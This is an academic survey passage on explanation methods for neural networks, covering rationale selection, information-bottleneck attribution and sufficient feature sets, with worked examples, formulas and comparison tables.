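Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, look for codes by attacking the predictor. Suppose the selector picks a full stop in positive reviews but not in negative ones, so the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. A third network, the attacker, can then select a full stop from a negative review and make the predictor classify the review as positive. The method, A2I, trains the attacker to find such selections and trains the predictor to give both classes equal probability on them, so the selector gains nothing by using them.

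This could also teach the predictor to ignore real opinions, because a negative review may contain some praise. Liu and colleagues prove that a positive phrase still gets a probability of at least 0.75 if it appears at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, half of the training signal for the phrase is 1 and the other half is 0.5, which averages to 0.75.

The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model but only about half the time against A2I. The successful attacks may not all have used meaningless patterns. Beer reviews discuss several aspects, so an attacker could take praise for the smell from a review with a poor rating for appearance.

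A separate experiment gives weaker support. Liu and colleagues trained a selector to show 10% of the words, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on aroma, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns that the selector had linked to the label. But the selector's training didn't reward linking its choices to the label, and the high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so the predictor may have memorised its training data.

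In nine tests on beer reviews, A2I raised the standard model's F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points, averaging 4.4. Each result comes from a single training run. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, averaged five runs on two beer and two hotel datasets and found gains of only 0.3 to 1.8 points. Their comparison used selections of a different length, about 15% of the words, but chance probably explains part of the larger gains in the single-run tests.

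### Remarks about the wrong aspect

The third failure comes from correlated ratings and can occur without a code or a bad starting point. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its palate too, so a remark about the palate can predict the smell rating well, and the maximum mutual information criterion may select it.

Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three yes-or-no features representing the remarks on smell, the overall verdict and the remarks on palate. Each matches the smell label 90% of the time and so carries 0.53 bits of information about it, which means the criterion scores the remarks on smell no higher than the other two.

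Their fix compares groups of data, which they call environments. Suppose 50% of reviews praise the smell in one environment and 60% do in another. In both environments, a review that praises the smell has a 0.9 probability of a positive label. For reviews with a positive overall verdict, that probability rises from 0.9 in the first environment to 0.926 in the second, and for reviews that praise the palate, it rises to 0.912. Only the remarks on smell have a stable relationship with the label.

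The method, INVRAT, trains two predictors on the selected words and gives only one of them the environment each review comes from. If this information improves the predictions, the relationship between the words and the label varies across environments, and the method penalizes the selector. Chang and colleagues also prove, under the assumptions of their example, that stable words give the lowest loss in the worst possible new environment.

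The first test of INVRAT used film reviews with added commas and full stops. The punctuation agreed with the label in 90% of reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% in the test data. The standard model selected the added punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. INVRAT never selected it and was 87.1% accurate.

Chang and colleagues deliberately trained on beer reviews in which the ratings of different aspects were closely correlated. The table gives F1 for selections of 20 words and, in brackets, accuracy on reviews whose ratings were less correlated.

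| Aspect | Standard model | With prediction from unselected words | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 (77.7%) | 14.5 (82.6%) | 53.5 (81.3%) |
| Aroma | 34.3 (78.9%) | 35.8 (83.0%) | 42.6 (81.9%) |
| Palate | 21.6 (77.1%) | 22.6 (79.8%) | 48.0 (80.5%) |

The standard model's precision for appearance was 13.5%, compared with the 96.3% that Lei and colleagues reported after removing the most correlated reviews. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but the choice of training data probably accounts for much of the gap. Poor word selection is hard to detect from accuracy. The model that also predicted from unselected words was the most accurate on appearance, although few of its selected words concerned appearance.

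INVRAT needs data divided into suitable environments. Chang and colleagues divided the beer reviews according to how well the ratings of other aspects predicted the target rating, but most datasets have no such ratings. Liu and colleagues object that dividing the data usefully requires knowing the misleading features, and that there may be many unknown ones.

They propose to drop the maximum mutual information criterion and measure what happens when the selected words are removed. Their method, MRD, looks for the selection that maximises

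D(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X₋S))

where X₋S is the text without the selected words. If the remarks on smell settle the smell label, removing the remarks on palate changes nothing, just as removing a random word changes nothing.

MRD also does not reward the selector for encoding the label in the mask. It trains the predictor on full texts and on texts with the selected words removed, never on the selected words alone. Such a code would help the predictor recover the label from the remaining words, which would lower the selector's score.

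These are average F1 scores from five runs with about 10% of the words selected. MCD is an earlier alternative to the maximum mutual information criterion.

| Dataset | Standard model | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel, location | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel, service | 43.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
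| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

Across these datasets and three selection lengths, MRD had the highest F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Its largest gain was 10.4 points over MCD, on palate. These scores aren't comparable with those of Chang and colleagues. On appearance, the standard model scored 73.5 here with 20% of the words, while their standard model scored 12.3 with 20 words.

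The argument for MRD is based on the assumption that the label depends on the text only through the relevant remarks. This would be true if someone had read the remarks on smell and then assigned the rating, but the reviewers rated the beer themselves after tasting it. If a reviewer writes only "smells fine" about the smell, enthusiasm about the palate can be a clue to the smell rating, and removing it would change the predicted rating. MRD can therefore reduce the selection of remarks about other aspects but can't rule it out.

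Repeated evidence is another difficulty. If a review praises the smell in three places and the length limit lets the selector remove only one, the prediction may hardly change. The same limit can prevent a selector from meeting the margin that Yu and colleagues require.

### Finding the rest of the evidence

Repetition causes a different problem for the maximum mutual information criterion. Suppose two phrases each match the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first phrase provides 0.53 bits, but the second adds only 0.21. Once the selector has found one of them, it has much less reason to look for the other. Liu and colleagues call this diminishing marginal returns. (The exclusive-or of two coins is an exception.)

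They checked for this effect by replacing some of the words that people had marked with other words from the same review. The predictor's loss fell quickly as the share of marked words rose to about 60%, and more slowly after that. The norm, or length, of the predictor's internal vector for the text grew at an increasing rate as the share of marked words rose.

The N2R method therefore trains the selector to maximise this norm, while the predictor still learns to predict the label. The idea is that a network responds strongly to the kinds of input it has learned to use and weakly to unfamiliar ones. The figures are average F1 scores from five runs with about 15% of the words selected.

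| Dataset | Mutual information | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combination did best on all four datasets, so these results support supplementing mutual information more than abandoning it. Liu and colleagues suggest that mutual information guides the selector early in training, when the selector has found little of the evidence, and that the norm helps it find the rest. N2R's overlap with the marked words was comparable to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and sometimes better.

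A large norm shows that the predictor responds strongly to the selected words, but not why it does. If the predictor had learned to treat full stops as a sign of a positive review, full stops might produce a large norm too. N2R therefore has no obvious protection against encoding.

Whether a selector should find all the evidence also depends on the purpose. Human annotators mark every relevant phrase, so a selector that stops after one phrase has lower recall when scored against their annotations. Someone who wants the shortest text that supports the label may need only one phrase.

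## Limiting information with noise instead of deleting inputs

A rationale either shows a word or hides it. Adding noise allows every degree in between, from slightly blurring a value to replacing it. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to image classifiers. Its method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), adds as much noise as it can inside a trained network while preserving the prediction. It then scores each part of the image by how much information still gets through, measured in bits.

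### An exchange rate between bits

Like VIBI, IBA takes its objective from the information bottleneck principle, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. It looks for a summary Z of the input X that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

The parameter β sets how much information about the output a detail must add for each bit it takes to keep. With β = 0.1, a detail that takes 5 bits is worth keeping only if it adds more than 0.5 bits about the output. A β of zero keeps everything, and a very large β keeps nothing. VIBI uses this tradeoff to choose words or patches, while IBA uses it to set the amount of noise.

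The noise goes into the activations, the numbers that a middle layer of the network computes from the image. For an activation R,

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with the mean and variance that R has across many images. At λ = 1, the activation passes unchanged. At λ = 0, only noise passes, which amounts to marginal replacement inside the network, with a separate draw for each activation. The later layers process Z with their original weights.

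### The bound for a single activation

Calculating I(R; Z) exactly would require the distribution of Z over all images, which is intractable. Schulz and colleagues use a reference distribution Q(Z) instead. It is normal, has the mean and variance of R, and treats all activations as independent. The information is then

I(R; Z) = E[D(P(Z | R) ‖ Q(Z))] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The last term is subtracted and can't be negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound. An activation that lies d standard deviations from its mean contributes

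−log₂(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²d² − 1] / (2 ln 2)

bits to this bound. The table shows how the figures fall as the noise rises. The last two columns are averages for a normally distributed activation with the same λ in every image.

| Share of noise, 1 − λ | Score at the mean (d = 0) | Score at d = 2 | Average bound | Actual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.61 | 4.95 | 3.19 | 3.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 2.95 | 1.73 | 1.66 |
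| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is fairly tight for one activation, but assuming that activations are independent causes much larger errors. If 100 activations are copies of one another and each is half noise, together they carry 3.3 bits, but summing their individual bounds gives 64 bits.

The upper bound on the information that passes through the chosen layer also holds only on average over many images. For a single image, the score measures how far the noisy activations at that layer depart from the assumed distribution Q, and it can be lower than the score computed with the true distribution of Z. For example, at half noise, an activation two standard deviations from its mean scores 1.18 bits with Q but 1.58 bits with the true distribution.

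### Fitting the noise

For each image, IBA minimises

cross-entropy + β Σ D(P(Zᵢ | R) ‖ Q(Zᵢ))

where the cross-entropy measures how badly the noisy network predicts the label, and the sum runs over all activations in the layer. The procedure is:

1. Start with λ ≈ 0.993 everywhere, which adds almost no noise.
2. Run ten copies of the image through the network with different noise, and adjust λ to lower the loss. Do this ten times, for 100 runs in total, blurring λ across neighbouring locations to prevent a grid pattern.
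3. Add up the divergences at each location and stretch the resulting map to the size of the image.

Alternatively, a second network can learn from the whole training set to predict λ, and then produce a map without further fitting. The fitted version generally gave better results. Sarpong and Commey caution that any trained mask predictor is an extra model that itself needs checking.

The next table shows how often ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labeled images correctly with the noise added. Without noise, it labeled 76.0% correctly. In the table, k is the number of activations in the layer, so β = 10/k means a penalty of ten times the average score.

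| β | λ fitted to each image | λ from a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

The classifier became far more accurate with fitted noise than without it. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the noise suppressing evidence against the label. But the fitting uses the correct label, so the placement of the noise can supply an answer that the network didn't reach by itself, which is a form of encoding. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes at most ten bits, while the whole layer passes tens of thousands. The trained network, which predicts λ without access to the label, produced almost no gain in accuracy at any setting.

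### Why low scores say more than high ones

A location scores exactly zero only if λ is 0 there, which means the later layers received only noise from it. If the network still made its prediction, the location's activations were not necessary for that prediction. This follows from the run itself, whether or not Q is a good approximation.

However, Schulz and colleagues note that when there is no noise, the network might still use information that it does not need. For example, in a photograph of two dogs, either dog may be enough for the label "dog", so the method may discard one even though the network normally responds to both.

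A high score is harder to interpret, because it shows that information was available to the later layers, but they may not have used it. The fitting starts with every location open and takes only ten steps, so a location may score highly because the procedure hasn't closed it yet. An unusual activation also scores higher than an ordinary one at the same noise level (1.18 bits against 0.46 at half noise), even if the later layers ignore both.

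Even a low score doesn't always mean that a region was unnecessary for the prediction. At β = 1000/k or more, the map is uniformly uninformative, but the probability of the correct class also falls to zero, so the map doesn't show what the prediction needed. Scores near zero can also add up over thousands of activations. Each activation in a middle layer depends on a patch of pixels, and these patches overlap, so information from an image region with a low score may have reached the later layers through a neighbouring location.

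### Tests against other heatmaps

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on two classifiers. In the degradation test, they blanked out square tiles of each image, starting once with the highest-scoring tiles and once with the lowest. They plotted the classifier's confidence for each order and measured the area between the two curves. In the box test, they counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

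Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in the table, adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a blank input to the real one. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
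| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, fitted to each image | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, trained network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

The degradation results don't show whether IBA or Guided Grad-CAM is better, especially since Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on this test and used the recommended settings for the other methods. IBA's lead in the box test is large, but the box only marks the object, and the classifier may have relied on other parts of the image. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a classifier that might recognise a locomotive by the train tracks.

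### Noise on the pixels

Placing the noise in the first layers, or on the image itself, would avoid stretching a coarse map, but the bound badly overestimates the information there because neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which IBA highlights a broom in a deep layer of VGG-16, but the broom disappears from the map in the earliest layers.

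InputIBA first runs IBA at a deep layer. It then trains a generative model to find a noisy version of the image that produces the same distribution of activations at that layer. Finally, it fits a mask to the pixels, using this noisy image as the reference in place of Q.

Because the reference now depends on the image, the divergence, measured in bits, no longer bounds the information that passes. If the generative model kept a pixel in full, the formula gives that pixel a divergence of zero no matter how much of it the final mask keeps. The final step is therefore not penalized for keeping a pixel that the earlier step kept by mistake. Zhang and colleagues present the mask itself as the explanation.

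On a refined box test with 1,000 images, InputIBA scored 0.476, compared with 0.356 for IBA and 0.155 for Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.421, although Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that it reconstructs features of the image instead of explaining the prediction. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful to the model. InputIBA also worked on a recurrent network for film reviews, where IBA gave high scores to every word. InputIBA took 24 seconds per image on VGG-16.

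### Counting inputs instead of bits

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, keep a set S of inputs fixed, randomise the rest, and measure the expected change in the output f:

D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²]

Here y equals x on S and takes random values elsewhere. The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set S with D(S) ≤ ε. The name comes from data compression, where a shorter description usually means a larger error in the reconstruction, but the rate here is a number of inputs rather than bits.

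The lender approves only applicants who meet three independent conditions, each with probability 1/2. For an approved applicant, the distortion is 0.44 with nothing fixed, 0.38 with one condition fixed, 0.25 with two and 0 with all three. For a refused applicant, it is only 0.06 with nothing fixed. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore selects all three conditions for the approved applicant and none for the refused one, as the penalty of 0.5 bits per feature did.

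Finding the smallest set is computationally hard, so Macdonald and colleagues give each input a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and mix the input with noise as IBA does. They then minimise D(s) + γ Σ sᵢ, where γ is the penalty for keeping an input. They estimate the distortion D(s) by passing means and variances through the network layer by layer, as if all the activations were normally distributed.

Their objective differs from IBA's, whose loss falls when noise removes evidence against the prediction. Their objective measures distortion, which rises whenever the output moves in either direction, so an input that lowers the model's confidence may have to be kept. The result therefore better describes the model's actual output.

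Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on 50 images of handwritten digits and 50 colour photographs, adding inputs back in order of their scores. On the digits, distortion fell faster than with any of the seven other approaches, which included SHAP and LIME. On the photographs, it fell fastest at first, but other methods did better once many pixels had been added back. The method minimises nearly the same quantity that the test estimates, so we would expect it to have some advantage.

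*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) applies the mask to the components of other representations of the input, with applications to audio and urban simulations. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) penalises the divergence between the mask's distribution and one that shows each value independently with probability r. If r is 0.1, always showing a value adds 3.3 bits to the penalty and always hiding it adds 0.15 bits, however much information the value carries.

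### Transformers and the choice of layer

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied IBA to language models and reported better results than Integrated Gradients and LIME on four datasets. The choice of layer is a more obvious problem in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025), Hong, Kim and colleagues ran IBA on different layers for the same prediction. One layer's map highlighted a barrel, while others highlighted the top or the bottom of some wheels. No layer consistently gave the best map across images.

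Averaging the maps from several layers improved the test scores, but only for images that the model classified with high confidence. Their own method, CoIBA, gives each patch a single λ and applies it in every layer of a chosen range, so that each layer receives the noisy output of the one before. It maximises

I(Z_L; Y) − (1/L) Σ β_l I(Z_{l−1}; Z_l)

where L is the number of layers with noise. A patch with λ = 0 is then replaced by noise in all of these layers, which supports a stronger claim that the prediction didn't need it. Hong and colleagues report more faithful maps than earlier methods.

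The user still has to choose the range of layers. Hong and colleagues started at layer 4 in the smaller model and layer 8 in the larger one. A transformer's attention can copy information from any patch to any other, so information from a patch that scores zero may have reached other patches before the noise began.

### Images with captions

CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a text. It has no class label to preserve, so M2IB, the method in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), looks for the parts of the image that preserve the match with the text, and the parts of the text that preserve the match with the image.

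*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists four weaknesses of this approach. Its scores vary between runs because the noise is random, depend on β, can't show that a feature counts against the match, and don't directly measure a feature's effect on the match. The paper's method, NIB, multiplies all the activations z in a layer by one number λ, lets the variance of the added noise go to zero, and adds up the gradients of the match as λ rises from 0 to 1. The resulting scores can be negative and add up to the total change in the match.

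This solves the four problems by removing the bottleneck. Without noise, λz contains the same information as z for any λ above zero, because dividing by λ recovers z. The method is then Integrated Gradients applied to a middle layer, with zero as the starting point. Its scores are in units of similarity between image and text rather than bits.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much the match fell when only the important parts remained. For text from the Conceptual Captions dataset, the drop was 0.27 with NIB, 0.80 with RISE, a method based on random masks, and 1.71 with M2IB. For images, the drops were closer, with 0.94 for NIB and 1.12 for M2IB. NIB's text results are less convincing than they look, because raising the number of steps from 5 to 20 should make the sum of gradients more accurate, but it increased the drop on all three datasets, for example from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k. The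 choice of layer also still mattered. On ImageNet, layer 3 was better than layer 9 for images and much worse for text.

*TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) addresses pairs that don't match. It cites a finding that over half of the clips and captions in large video datasets are misaligned. When a caption is wrong, a bottleneck method still produces a map of the parts of the image that are supposed to explain it. TIB predicts a variance for each sample and uses it both to weaken the pressure to fit the other half of the pair and to set the amount of noise. In the basic objective, that pressure is a quarter as strong at a variance of 4 as at a variance of 1. But the formula calculates the variance from only one half of the pair, so if the network that predicts it were trained once and then reused, it would give an image the same variance with the right caption as with a wrong one.

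### Revealing information along a path

When noise is fitted to the label, where the noise is placed can reveal information about the label. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, avoid this by setting the noise schedule in advance. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts from random images in which every pixel is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. It gradually moves the means to the real pixel values while shrinking the variances, and credits each pixel with its share of the change in the model's average output.

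In the earlier example, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the person has x = 1. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the average output is 2 − (μ − 1)² − v. This rises from 0 at the start of the path to 1.94 at the end, where μ = 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The score of x is therefore 1.94, of which 1 comes from moving the mean and 0.94 from reducing the variance. The Shapley value is 2, and Integrated Gradients from x = 0 gives 1.

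The example also shows a limit that Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge. The scores add up to the change in the average output around the input, which differs slightly from the actual output, 2.

Reveal-IG was compared with other gradient methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50. The insertion test restores pixels in order of their scores, and the deletion test removes them in that order. The last column gives the correlation, across random sets of pixels, between a set's total score and the effect of removing it.

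| Method | Insertion and deletion, positive scores first | Insertion and deletion, largest scores of either sign first | Share of positive scores on the object | Correlation with effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| Guided IG | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.579 | 0.036 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.614 | 0.021 |
| Blur-IG | 0.085 | 0.199 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
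| Reveal-IG | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.596 | 0.080 |

Reveal-IG's clearest advantage is in distinguishing evidence for the class from evidence against it. When the sign of the evidence doesn't matter, Blur-IG, which moves from a blurred image to a sharp one, does equally well. Even the best correlation, 0.080, is very low, although Schulz and colleagues found low values for every method when they masked single pixels. The comparison doesn't include IBA or its successors, so it can't show whether a fixed schedule is better than fitted noise.

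For tables, Reveal-IG starts from each column's distribution and gradually concentrates it on the person's value. It samples each column separately, so it can create impossible combinations of values. On three regression datasets, its scores were more stable than KernelSHAP's when the inputs changed slightly, but KernelSHAP was better at identifying which features raised or lowered the prediction. On the bicycle-rental data, one explanation took Reveal-IG about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for KernelSHAP.

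## Sufficient sets: guarantees, computing cost and limits

A sufficient set is a subset of features that still yields the prediction, with certainty or with a stated probability, when the other features are unknown or varied. This is a stronger claim than IBA supports. When IBA replaces part of an image with noise and the classifier keeps its label, the test covers only the noise that IBA drew, and other values might still have changed the label.

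### Certain and probable sufficiency

In the strict form, a set S is sufficient for an input x if the model gives the same output whenever the features in S keep their values, whatever values the others take. The smallest guarantees that Huang and Marques-Silva propose to list are strict sufficient sets. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study the probabilistic form, which requires

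P(f(X) = f(x) | X_S = x_S) ≥ δ

They consider yes-or-no features and draw the hidden ones as independent fair coin flips.

One small rule in their paper outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 0. Suppose a bank uses this rule to approve a payment if the customer has confirmed it and the recipient is known, or if the payment is small. Payment A is confirmed, small and goes to a known recipient, so the bank approves it. Payment B is confirmed, large and goes to an unknown recipient, so the bank blocks it. The table gives the probability that the decision stays the same, followed by the message length from *Learning to Explain*.

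| Features kept | Payment A (approved) | Payment B (blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625, 0.68 bits | 0.375, 1.42 bits |
| Confirmation | 0.75, 0.42 bits | 0.25, 2 bits |
| Recipient | 0.75, 0.42 bits | 0.5, 1 bit |
| Size | 1, 0 bits | 0.75, 0.42 bits |
| Confirmation and recipient | 1, 0 bits | 0.5, 1 bit |
| Confirmation and size | 1, 0 bits | 0.5, 1 bit |
| Recipient and size | 1, 0 bits | 1, 0 bits |

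The rule involves no randomness, so the message length is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability in the same cell. The mutual-information criterion and probabilistic sufficiency therefore rank the sets identically, but the user fixes the number of features k for the first and the probability threshold δ for the second. With k = 1, the criterion selects size for both payments, although size alone doesn't determine the prediction for payment B. With δ = 0.7, any single feature is sufficient for payment A, but size is the only single feature sufficient for payment B. Strict sufficiency requires both recipient and size for payment B.

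For payment A, confirmation and recipient together are strictly sufficient, and neither can be dropped, which makes the set subset-minimal. Size alone is also sufficient, so a smaller set exists. A search that starts with all three features and drops them one at a time can end with either set, depending on the order.

The strict form ignores how common each value is. If only one payment in a hundred were large, the bank would approve over 99% of payments, and the empty set would be sufficient for payment A at δ = 0.95. The strict form would still require either size or both confirmation and recipient. The strict form also does not select the "overall result" field that a classifier of test results ignores, because the tests can vary while the field stays fixed. However, a strict set may include features only because of combinations of values that never occur.

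### The cost of finding the smallest set

There are 2^d subsets of d features, and checking one exactly requires computing the share of all possible values for the hidden features that preserves the output. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for logical rules and any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. NP reflects the search through subsets, and PP reflects the exact probabilities. The result extends to neural networks because they can represent any such rule.

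Sampling makes the checking much easier. To distinguish sets with a probability of at least δ from sets below δ − γ, it is enough to take

n ≥ 2 ln 3 / γ²

random samples for a test that is right at least two times in three. For γ = 0.05, that is 879 samples, and repeating the test makes errors as rare as the user wants.

The search is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d. With α = 1/2, the theorem rules out a general guarantee of √d, which for an image of 784 pixels would allow a set up to 28 times the smallest size.

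The proof builds a model that outputs 1 if either a small block of inputs satisfies a logical formula or every input in a very long row is 1. If the formula has a solution, a small set of inputs makes the output nearly certain; otherwise, every sufficient set must include almost the whole row. An algorithm that always found a sufficient set even roughly close to the smallest size could therefore be used to determine whether the formula has a solution, and no fast method is known for that.

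A fast method for arbitrary neural networks therefore can't guarantee the smallest sufficient set, or even one close to the smallest size. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result and that people regularly solve such problems in practice. A method may still find the smallest set for a particular prediction, but showing this requires evidence about that prediction, such as an exhaustive search or a proof that no smaller set works. Wäldchen and colleagues recommend rate-distortion optimisation for practical use, but it provides neither.

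### Additive models

Restricting the model can make the smallest set much easier to find. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks that process each feature separately and add up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

The model predicts "yes" if the total is at least zero. Their form of sufficiency is strict, except that the other features may vary only within a chosen distance of their actual values.

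Suppose the total is 5.5, and changes to five features could lower it by at most 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Letting the last three vary lowers the total by at most 4, so fixing the first two is enough. Fixing only one feature is never enough, since the other four could lower the total by at least 7. In general, the smallest set consists of the features with the largest possible reductions. A search that drops features in an arbitrary order might free the feature worth 4 first. It could then free only one more feature, worth 1, and would end with three fixed features instead of two.

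The method finds the largest reduction for each feature with a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in a region produces a particular output. The method estimates each reduction only precisely enough to rank the features. It then uses binary search to find how many features to fix, so the number of checks on the full model grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For an ordinary network, finding the smallest set can require checking every subset.

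The table compares average figures for this method and for a search that drops features one at a time, in an order based on the model's sensitivity to them.

| Data | Features, new method | Features, dropping one at a time | Seconds, new method | Seconds, dropping one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 | 408 |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 250 |

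Bassan and colleagues report substantial speedups, but their method was slower on the home-equity loan data. On the credit data, dropping features in a good order was almost as effective as their method at finding small sets.

Using 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each verifier check took only 5 to 7 seconds and gave smaller sets. However, only 31% of the sets for the credit data and 25% of those for the home-equity loans were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow dips in the individual functions.

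The guarantee that a sufficient set fixes the prediction depends on how far the other features may vary. If that distance is small enough, no allowed change to the input alters the prediction, and even the empty set is sufficient. A sufficient set therefore isn't very informative unless the distance is reported with it. The verifiers that check the guarantee can't yet handle the largest networks.

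### Certificates from queries alone

An auditor who can only run a model can't use a verifier. Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, search for probabilistic sufficient sets using only the model's predictions. Their main application is classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, which consist of thousands of points. MiSS divides each shape into 16 or 40 regions and replaces the hidden ones with patches from other shapes. The search works as follows:

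1. A logic solver proposes a set of regions.
2. MiSS samples replacements for the other regions, usually until it is confident that the probability of the original prediction is above or below the threshold τ.
3. If the set fails, MiSS rules out all its subsets. If it passes, MiSS looks only for smaller sets.
4. When the solver proves that no candidates remain, the last set that passed is the smallest.

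If time runs out before the last step, the user has a set that passed the test but no proof that it is the smallest.

Ruling out the subsets of a failed set is valid only if adding a region never makes a sufficient set insufficient. This monotonicity always holds for strict sufficiency, but Xing and Lagniez must assume it for the probabilistic form. Payment B violates it at a threshold of 0.7. Size alone preserves the decision with probability 0.75, but adding confirmation lowers this to 0.5. A search that tested the pair first would wrongly rule out size alone. MiSS would avoid this error because it starts by testing each feature alone, but it could make the same mistake with larger sets. The proof also assumes that every test result is correct, although a test on random samples can be wrong.

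For one of two classifiers trained on the ModelNet40 collection of shapes, the sets from MiSS preserved the prediction 87.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% to 65.8% for four rule-based methods. MiSS has an advantage on this measure because it tests its sets for this property during the search. On the ShapeNet collection, all the methods scored between 93% and 98%. The first sufficient set that MiSS found on ModelNet40 scored almost the same as the final one, at 86.9%, and took 23 seconds instead of 39. Continuing the search may still produce a smaller set, but this score doesn't measure size.

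### An honest selector and an adversarial one

Sufficiency also matters when a model predicts only from selected features and the selector may encode the answer in its choice of them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses error rates to bound how much information the selected values carry. Its design comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a verifier checks claims from unreliable sources.

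An honest selector, Merlin, picks features that help a classifier, Arthur, give the correct class. An adversarial selector, Morgana, picks features of the same input that lead to the wrong class. Arthur's input does not indicate which selector chose the features, and Arthur can answer "don't know".

Suppose all pictures of boats and islands contain both sea and sky. Without an adversary, the honest selector could show sea for boats and sky for islands, and the classifier could learn this code. The adversarial selector can exploit the code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, which the classifier would label an island. To avoid this error, the classifier has to output "don't know" when shown only sea or sky, and the honest selector then does better by showing the boat itself. The attacker in A2I works similarly on text.

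Let ε_c be the highest rate, over the two classes, at which the classifier fails to give the correct class with the honest selector. Let ε_s be the highest rate at which it gives the wrong class with the adversarial one. The bound is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − r / (1 − ε_c + r/B), with r = κε_s/α

Precision is the average probability that another input with the same values for the selected features belongs to the same class. This probability is computed with the subset of features held fixed, so information encoded in the choice of features can't raise precision. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.

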